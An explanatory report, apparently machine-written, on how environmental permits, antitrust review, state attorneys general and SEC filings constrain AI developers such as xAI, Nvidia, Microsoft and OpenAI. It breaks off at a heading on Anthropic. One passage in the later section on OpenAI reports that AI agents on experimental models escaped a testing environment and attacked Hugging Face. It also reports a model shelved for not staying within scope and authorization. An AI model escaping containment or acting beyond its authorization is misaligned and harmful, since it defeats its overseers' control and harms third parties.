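The Justice Department cited national security and claimed that the government's control over law enforcement allowed it to end a citizen's lawsuit. xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on its chatbot, Grok, for targeting. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the EPA could take part in the case but couldn't end it over the plaintiffs' objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

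On October 30 the federal judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, writing that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air plan. Her ruling rejected the reasoning behind the state's exemption, three months after the state had declared the turbines lawful. She hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and neither ruling ordered the company to switch anything off.

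### What residents and xAI want

People who live near the Southaven plant object to the noise as well as the pollution. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night because of the turbines. Others spend less time outdoors or invite relatives with breathing problems less often. The area already had too much ozone, which NOx makes worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the plaintiffs now put the site's potential NOx emissions above 5,000 tons a year. That is 20 times the major-source threshold.

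Residents also say officials didn't listen. More than 200 attended the February hearing, and nobody spoke in favour of the project, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). The board then voted on an election day, in a city nearly three hours away.

xAI says it is replacing the temporary turbines as quickly as it can with a plant that has a full permit, and that it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment. It told the Mississippi Free Press (2026) that the permit would bring jobs and lasting economic growth. The wider Southaven development is expected to create 100 jobs, according to Harress. By supplying its own power, xAI also avoids some of the grid costs that other customers might have to share, but the neighbours bear more of the pollution.

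### When a town says no

Zoning gives local politicians a more direct veto. In September 2025, Google withdrew its request to rezone more than 460 acres in Indianapolis for a data centre, shortly before a council vote it seemed likely to lose. A month earlier, St. Charles, Missouri, had adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents opposed a large proposal there.

A refusal can also change a project without stopping it. In August 2025 Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer kept the site, which was under the county's authority, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

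The best-known count of such disputes, by the security company 10a Labs' project Data Center Watch, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It put the total blocked or delayed in the following three months at $98 billion. Its researchers used news reports, public records and local groups' statements. The totals rely on the values that developers announced, and delayed projects may still go ahead, so they are better evidence of growing opposition than of lost computing power. They also don't show how many developers built elsewhere.

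Opposition has kept growing since then. In the November 2026 elections, voters across the country overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects and initiatives, according to Harress. *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* lists more than 70 legal matters involving data centres taken on by Earthjustice, the environmental law group that published it. That figure excludes other groups' work and doesn't show how many of the projects Earthjustice has stopped.

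### Did the permits slow xAI down?

The four-day exemption in July 2025 probably affected xAI's schedule more than any other decision. The state didn't issue an air permit for the site until March 11, 2026, which was 222 days after the first turbines arrived. If xAI had needed that permit before running any of them, it would have had to find other power for Colossus 2 or wait. The permit office had a great deal of leverage over the training schedule, and an official gave up most of it by accepting that the turbines were mobile.

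Once xAI had its permit, equipment supply constrained it more than permitting did. Supply problems delayed the permanent turbines, and the state responded by extending the exemption. The permit still affected the choice of equipment, because the permanent plant has to meet limits that most of the temporary turbines didn't.

A fine would probably not change much. The Clean Air Act allows a penalty of $124,426 per day of violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million, roughly 0.2% of the Southaven data centre's reported $20 billion cost. An order to switch off the turbines would matter far more, because the data centre would immediately lose much of its power.

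A company with enough money can move easily, though moving takes time. xAI went from Tennessee to Mississippi in the same month that Shelby County issued its permit. This doesn't prove that it moved to avoid the county, since it may have wanted land for a larger plant. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had applied to power a $24 billion site in Texas with 4 gigawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without burning it. Fuel cells still need an air permit, but this time the company asked for one while the data centre was still being planned.

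The lawsuits and local opposition have not visibly reduced how much the company builds. In November, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts of the company's data centres under construction across several sites. Two more data centres in Southaven were due to open by the end of the year. The company might have built faster without the disputes, but so far the air permits and local objections seem to have changed its equipment more than the amount of computing it can build.

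## Antitrust staff and the review of AI deals

Frontier developers get much of their money, computing power and talent through deals with larger technology companies. In the United States, antitrust staff at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate these deals. They apply the Clayton Act, which bans purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. Either agency needs a court order to stop a purchase before it closes.

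### From filing to court

Companies planning a large merger or acquisition must first notify both agencies under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. In 2026 this generally applies to deals worth at least $133.9 million. The agencies then agree which of them will handle the case.

| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Buyer and seller | Before the deal closes |
| First review | Staff lawyers and economists at one agency | Usually 30 days |
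| Second request | The companies hand over documents and data | Often several months |
| Final review and staff recommendation | The same staff | Usually 30 days after both companies comply, or longer by agreement |
| Decision to sue | FTC commissioners, or the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Before the companies can close |
| Request to block the deal | A federal judge | Usually months |

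The review of most deals ends within the first 30 days. A second request, which demands internal documents, makes a deal much slower and more expensive.

Career officials investigate and make a recommendation, but political appointees decide whether to sue. At the FTC, the commissioners vote, and only Republicans have voted since President Trump removed the two Democratic members in March 2025. At the Justice Department, the attorney general can overrule the head of the Antitrust Division.

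An FTC lawsuit can end a deal even if the agency never has to prove its case. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and the FTC's commissioners voted unanimously to sue in December 2021. Nvidia gave up two months later, before any judge had ruled.

### Deals that need no filing

Many of the most important AI deals fall outside the filing rules. Purchases of non-voting shares are exempt, and Amazon and Google reportedly hold such shares in Anthropic. Buying a stake in a limited liability company normally counts only if it gives the buyer a right to at least half the profits, or at least half the assets if the company closes. Microsoft invested in such a company, OpenAI Global, LLC. A contract to supply cloud computing isn't an acquisition, even when the supplier also invests in the customer.

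A buyer can also license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff. The rules generally don't treat a non-exclusive licence as a sale of assets, because the start-up can still license the same technology to others. They don't treat employees as assets either. Microsoft made a deal of this kind with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. In June 2025 Meta combined two of the methods, paying about $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

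Big technology companies made many unreported purchases before the AI boom too. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 between 2010 and 2019, according to an FTC study cited in the agency's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Of these, 94 were above the size threshold for filing but went unreported for other reasons, such as an exemption.

Antitrust staff can investigate an unreported deal, and the Clayton Act still applies to it. But an unreported deal has no waiting period, so the money and engineers may already have moved by the time staff start investigating.

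### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to hand over documents about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its technology staff published their findings a year later, on January 17, 2025, with these publicly reported sums:

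| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments total $24.3 billion, and much of that money was due to return to the investors as payment for computing. Anthropic had promised Google more than Google had invested. The $4 billion Anthropic promised Amazon excludes any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion investment. According to one cloud company's internal documents, the company risked little because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

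The documents also showed how much influence an investor can have without owning a majority. At least one developer couldn't release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another called the partnership a "bridge" until its own model caught up. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams. Changing suppliers was also slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

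FTC staff concluded that the partnerships could tie developers to one supplier, limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about competitors. The staff did not assess whether anything was illegal. They had no evidence about how the discounts given to OpenAI and Anthropic compared with those that other large customers negotiated privately, so the documents can't show how large an advantage the two had.

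The study had little visible effect. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, warned about lock-in when it came out, but she was about to leave. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair three days later, had partly dissented. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) said AI could drive innovation and growth. In August the law firm Troutman still considered the study's significance uncertain, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025). The FTC hasn't publicly challenged any of the three partnerships since.

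### The UK inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It invited comments on December 8, 2023, and announced on March 5, 2025 that it had no power to investigate the partnership as a merger. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the review took 453 days, but the formal inquiry lasted one day.

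UK law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence over its policy. The next is de facto control, when an investor in practice decides that policy without a majority of the votes, and the highest is legal control. A merger exists only when someone reaches one of these levels for the first time. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The remaining question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and the CMA decided that it hadn't.

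This rule favours early investors. The CMA normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public. Microsoft gained its influence when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI, and kept the same level of control while OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable private companies.

Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, stressed that the partnership in its current form didn't qualify for review. The CMA added that it had not ruled out competition concerns about the partnership, according to National Technology's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. The campaign group Foxglove was among the critics of the decision. Six weeks earlier, the government, which was pressing regulators to support growth, had appointed a former head of Amazon's UK business as the CMA's interim chair. There is no public evidence that this affected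 the decision, and the legal reasoning is consistent with how the CMA treated Google's stake in Anthropic before he arrived.

In September 2024, the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore count as a merger in Britain even if it needs no filing in the United States.

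### Nvidia and Groq

The largest known deal of this kind is Nvidia's agreement with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, and another senior executive, Sunny Madra. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the value at $17 billion, while earlier reports put it at $20 billion.

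On September 9, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its licensing deal with the AI startup Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) attributes the account to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia says the agreement supports innovation, and Groq still operates as a separate company, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. The department had not announced an outcome by early December.

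Under the filing rules, officials must ignore a deal structure that companies chose to avoid filing. If the investigation showed that Nvidia had done this, the department could seek a civil penalty of about $53,000 a day. Over a full year, that would be about $19 million, or 0.1% of a $17 billion deal.

The department could also sue under the Clayton Act and ask a court to undo the agreement. That would threaten Nvidia far more, but a judge who cancelled the licence could hardly order Ross and the engineers to return to Groq, so review works much better before people change employers.

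### What the Google search case decided about AI

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. By the time he had to choose a remedy, many people were asking chatbots questions they used to type into Google.

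In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. The department feared that Google could extend its dominance from search to AI by owning part of its new competitors. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder for the company to raise money and help its larger rivals. On March 7, 2025, the department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI investments and asked only for advance notice of future ones. It said it had seen evidence that banning such investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry.

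The decision to drop it is hard to attribute to either career staff or politicians. The department made the change under the Trump administration, but four days before the Senate confirmed Gail Slater as head of the Antitrust Division. It also kept the demand that Google sell Chrome, the toughest part of the Biden administration's plan. Its explanation is plausible, because a remedy meant to help Google's competitors would have cut off money to one of them.

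In his main ruling on remedies, issued on September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome but barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI assistant, Gemini. For example, Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get access to its app store. Google also has to share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. It can still pay to be the default, but in December Mehta limited those contracts to one year.

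Generative AI led Mehta to extend the ruling's ban on exclusive deals to Gemini, so that Google couldn't repeat its search strategy with a new product. It also made him more cautious about stronger measures, because AI companies had enough money and users to challenge Google in a way that earlier search engines couldn't.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the department and the states asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won customers by competing fairly. Law360's *DOJ, Google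 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, so the appeal was still undecided in early December. They were still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order.

The remedy directly binds Google, a frontier developer. But it took almost five years and covers how Google distributes Gemini, leaving the company free to train any model it likes. It also fits a pattern, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by US agencies to break up large technology companies.

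### Binding orders from Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission moved faster in a dispute over Meta's WhatsApp. On October 15, 2025, Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, which left its own assistant as the only one on the service. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, names ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke among the assistants that people had been using there.

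The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In March, Meta let other AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which officials considered so high that it amounted to another ban. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and keep it until the investigation ends. Such an order requires an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Disobeying the order could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

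Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's complaint that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it. The complaint is fair about OpenAI, but less so about a start-up like Luzia. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's argument that technical strain justified the ban. The order can last until June 2029.

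This was the Commission's first interim order of this kind since 2019, and it still came 237 days after Meta announced its policy. AI time horizons would grow more than fourfold in that time at the rate assumed earlier. The order gave AI developers another way to reach customers, but didn't affect what they could train or release elsewhere.

China went much further when Meta bought Manus, a start-up whose AI agent can browse the web and write reports. Chinese founders had started its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022. In 2025 the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it on December 29 for more than $2 billion.

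China blocked the deal on national security grounds in April 2026, even though the company had moved to Singapore. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, ordered the deal undone, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). This was a foreign investment review rather than an antitrust case, but it had the effect that antitrust staff usually seek.

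By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the purchase. It was operating independently again by September 1, eight months after the sale. Its ownership remained unsettled, and Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

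### Changed deals and examined deals

Antitrust offices examined more AI deals than they changed.

| Case | Office | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia–Arm | FTC | Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022 |
| Microsoft–Inflection | CMA | Counted as a merger, then cleared in 2024 |
| Three cloud partnerships | FTC | Staff study in 2025, no order |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA | Closed in 2025 without jurisdiction |
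| Google search | Justice Department and federal court | Ban on exclusive deals for Gemini, under appeal |
| WhatsApp and AI assistants | European Commission | Free access restored for the length of the investigation |
| Meta–Manus | Chinese planning agency | Meta gave up the company in 2026 |
| Nvidia–Groq | Justice Department | No announced outcome by early December 2026 |

The offices stopped a purchase in only two of these cases, Arm and Manus, and both were ordinary takeovers. None of the offices undid a minority stake, a cloud partnership or a licence-and-hire deal. These are a few hand-picked, prominent cases, so they can't show how often review succeeds, but they do suggest that a deal's structure affects whether an office can stop it.

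A list of orders may also understate the offices' influence, because companies change their plans before anyone orders them to. FTC staff linked the return of partnerships and similar deals to the AI boom and "increased merger scrutiny". Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators in several places were asking about its influence. In January 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, it stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new computing capacity. The CMA took recent changes in the relationship into account, so the looser ties may have helped Microsoft avoid a full investigation.

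These choices also have good commercial explanations. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying, and its leaders had reportedly complained about the delays. A company that licenses a start-up's technology and hires its team can complete the deal within days and leave behind the start-up's debts, lawsuits and unwanted products. The threat of review also did not make every buyer cautious, since Meta bought Manus outright.

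The evidence for avoidance of antitrust review is strongest in the licence-and-hire deals. The best-known buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia) were all under antitrust investigation or facing lawsuits, and Nvidia had already failed to acquire Arm. But these companies also have the most money and the greatest need for AI engineers, so their legal troubles don't prove that they chose these deals to avoid review. The Justice Department's investigation of Groq could produce better evidence if it uncovers internal documents about why Nvidia chose a licence.

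Even if fear of review changed these deals, it changed their legal form more than their result. Nvidia got Groq's technology and its leaders, and Microsoft got most of Inflection's team. The start-ups survived as companies and could license their technology to others, but they lost the people most likely to turn them into serious competitors.

### Does competition make AI safer?

Antitrust law protects competition, and the staff who apply it don't normally judge whether a deal makes AI safer. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether protecting competition makes AI more or less safe.

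The case against concentration is that a few companies would control systems that everyone depends on. If most products ran on two or three models, one hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. Safety researchers who disagreed with their employer would have fewer places to go. A dominant investor could also push a developer to release a model early. Commercial contracts can restrict how a developer launches a model, as did the clause that barred one developer from releasing a model until it was ready on its partner's cloud. A developer might need its partner's permission to test a model with a small group of its own customers first.

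The case for allowing more cooperation starts with competitive pressure, since a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers could solve this by agreeing to wait together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product is close to what antitrust law was written to prevent. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project was careful and close to building human-level AI. If two large developers did this, they could expect an inquiry from the Justice Department.

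The two arguments concern different relationships, so they conflict less than they seem to. The FTC studied ties between developers and the companies that supply their computing. Breaking one of those ties wouldn't prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from warning each other about a dangerous flaw, although it could end some safety work between the partners. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, for instance, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

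Agreements between competing developers raise a harder conflict. Sharing test methods or reports of security flaws carries fairly little legal risk, but jointly deciding to delay a product carries a lot. Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department would currently challenge a proposed plan. The letter could make a limited safety agreement less risky, but it doesn't protect the companies from private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general.

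## State attorneys general and securities reviewers

State attorneys general can enforce antitrust law too, but they had more influence over OpenAI through charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so in practice it needed both states' attorneys general to accept its plan to become more like an ordinary company. When a developer wants to sell shares to the public, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review what it tells investors.

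### Who represents a charity's beneficiaries

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its property, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court. So state law lets the attorney general, an elected official in both Delaware and California, act for them. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore treated "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries she represented, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

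California's charity law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's lawyers and its critics still disagreed about how far the law reached, because the state where a corporation is registered normally governs its internal affairs. OpenAI (2025) mentioned the dispute in a May letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI had little to gain by winning, since Delaware was reviewing the same plan.

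An attorney general's charity staff can demand documents, object to a transfer of assets, ask a court to stop it, or negotiate terms. One coalition wanted California Attorney General Rob Bonta to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits. The coalition valued those assets at more than $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

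OpenAI had a strong reason to negotiate because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit could easily have lasted past that deadline, so the two offices could obtain terms without winning in court.

### OpenAI's two plans

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit business. In 2024 the company planned to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under the plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

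Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had investigated for about a year and a half.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The offices spent the next five months negotiating the details. Bonta's office signed an agreement dated October 27, and the next day Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. It also has Class N shares that let it choose the company's directors.

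California's terms appear in full in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). These are the main ones:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the board | The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Ends if the nonprofit's board gives up the Class N shares |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | No set staff or budget |
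| Committee chair | The chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings | Attends as an observer, without a vote |
| Priority of the mission | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns | No definition of a safety or security issue |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board | The other directors can serve on both boards |
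| Notice to California | 21 days' warning before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | No veto for the attorney general |
| Safety committee's powers | Advance notice to California of any material change | No minimum number of days |
| Meetings | Senior company staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and nonprofit directors do so twice a year | No list of what OpenAI must report |

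Delaware obtained most of the same commitments on control and safety. Its notice term is vaguer and provides only for "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counted 20 concessions across the two states' documents and called the rule giving priority to the mission the most important. Under this rule, if the directors suspect that a new model could help people attack hospital computers, they can't weigh that danger against the sales they would lose by waiting, and a shareholder would find it hard to sue them for delaying. But the rule only helps if the directors recognise that they have a safety problem.

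### Who obtained the changes

Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" from the two offices for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI also cited its talks with them and advice from civic leaders. Critics probably helped by making the plan politically difficult to approve, and OpenAI took one of their petitions seriously enough to send Bonta a rebuttal. But only the attorneys general had a legal duty to protect the charity and could credibly threaten to block the deal.

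Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was also suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. His lawyer complained in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general couldn't "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal. In May 2026 a jury decided that Musk had sued too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). The case may have pressured OpenAI during the talks, but no court imposed any of the terms.

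The safety committee's power to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved was OpenAI's own idea. OpenAI (2025) had told governments about it that February, and the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board decision on the committee's powers. The attorneys general made the power harder to remove. They kept the committee inside the nonprofit, and California required a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

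Jennings listed the priority of the mission and the separate chair among the conditions she had secured, which is good evidence that they came from the states. According to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, she and Bonta sent OpenAI a letter in September 2025 after parents blamed the company for their son's suicide, and OpenAI later promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

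Bonta also secured a commitment to keep both headquarters in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally assured him of this about two weeks before the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Keeping jobs in the state matters to an elected official but has little to do with the charity's purpose, which is to benefit all of humanity.

Other changes came from OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, and don't appear in either state's list. Microsoft received a 27% stake and kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 at the latest. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its remaining claim to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and that OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

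Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He had earlier valued that control at no less than $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025), and wanted OpenAI to pay the nonprofit for it. The nonprofit kept control, so OpenAI had no control to buy. If Weissman is right, the nonprofit has a very valuable stake but neither real control nor payment for losing it.

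### A year of tests

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a separate director, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. Nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal. Those nine could outvote the other two on whether to give up the Class N shares, so the 21 days' notice to California matters.

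A harder test of the safety terms came that July, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it had the authority to examine the testing system beforehand, but there is no public evidence that it did.

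In August OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*.

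The committee can order this kind of halt. But OpenAI presented the Astra decision as its own, and there is no public evidence that the committee ordered it or either of the pauses, or that an attorney general invoked the 2025 terms. The mission's priority may have made it easier for directors to accept the downsides, but so did the fear of another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The two attorneys general used their general investigative powers instead. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026). He served a subpoena at the end of that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Delaware also served one (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging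 Face hack*, Baker, 2026).

On November 16, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

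If the allegations are true, the memorandum's terms on sharing information didn't work well. OpenAI had promised California regular meetings and "timely information about its operations", yet a year later Bonta was suing partly because he couldn't get a full account of what had gone wrong. The memorandum contains no penalties for breaking it, but under the unfair-competition law Bonta can ask for fines and a court order.

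Critics believe OpenAI may also have broken the agreement by leaving out material facts. Bonta had promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed them all. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of the deal from his office. If it had, he could argue that his consent was no longer valid, but a court would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring that many investors had since relied on.

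Some of the critics' other complaints rely on terms that the memorandum does not contain. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly. No clause requires this, although the company must provide staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission.

Attorneys general who had no part in the restructuring have also acted. In June 2026, 42 of them were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). Such an order would restrict OpenAI's training far more than the 2025 terms have.

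### How the SEC reviews a share offering

In June 2026, OpenAI applied confidentially to sell shares. Companies going public usually start this way, by sending the SEC a draft registration statement that describes their business, finances, ownership and risks.

1. Career lawyers and accountants in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read the draft and send a comment letter, usually within about a month. They might ask the company to explain a figure or to make a vague warning more specific.
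2. The company replies in writing and amends the document. This can take several rounds.
3. The company publishes the registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.
4. Once the staff have no more questions, the company asks the SEC to declare the statement effective. It can then sell the shares.

By law, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after it is filed. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, includes the usual clause delaying this, which gives SEC staff time to finish their review.

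SEC staff check whether a company selling shares gives investors the information they need, not whether the shares are a good investment or the company's products are safe. People outside the SEC can suggest questions. Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI's offering, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be accurate even if the staff never raise a problem. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission that matters to the value of their shares. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated the claims properly. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts, but it excluded initial public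 offerings.

### Anthropic's warning about its own progress

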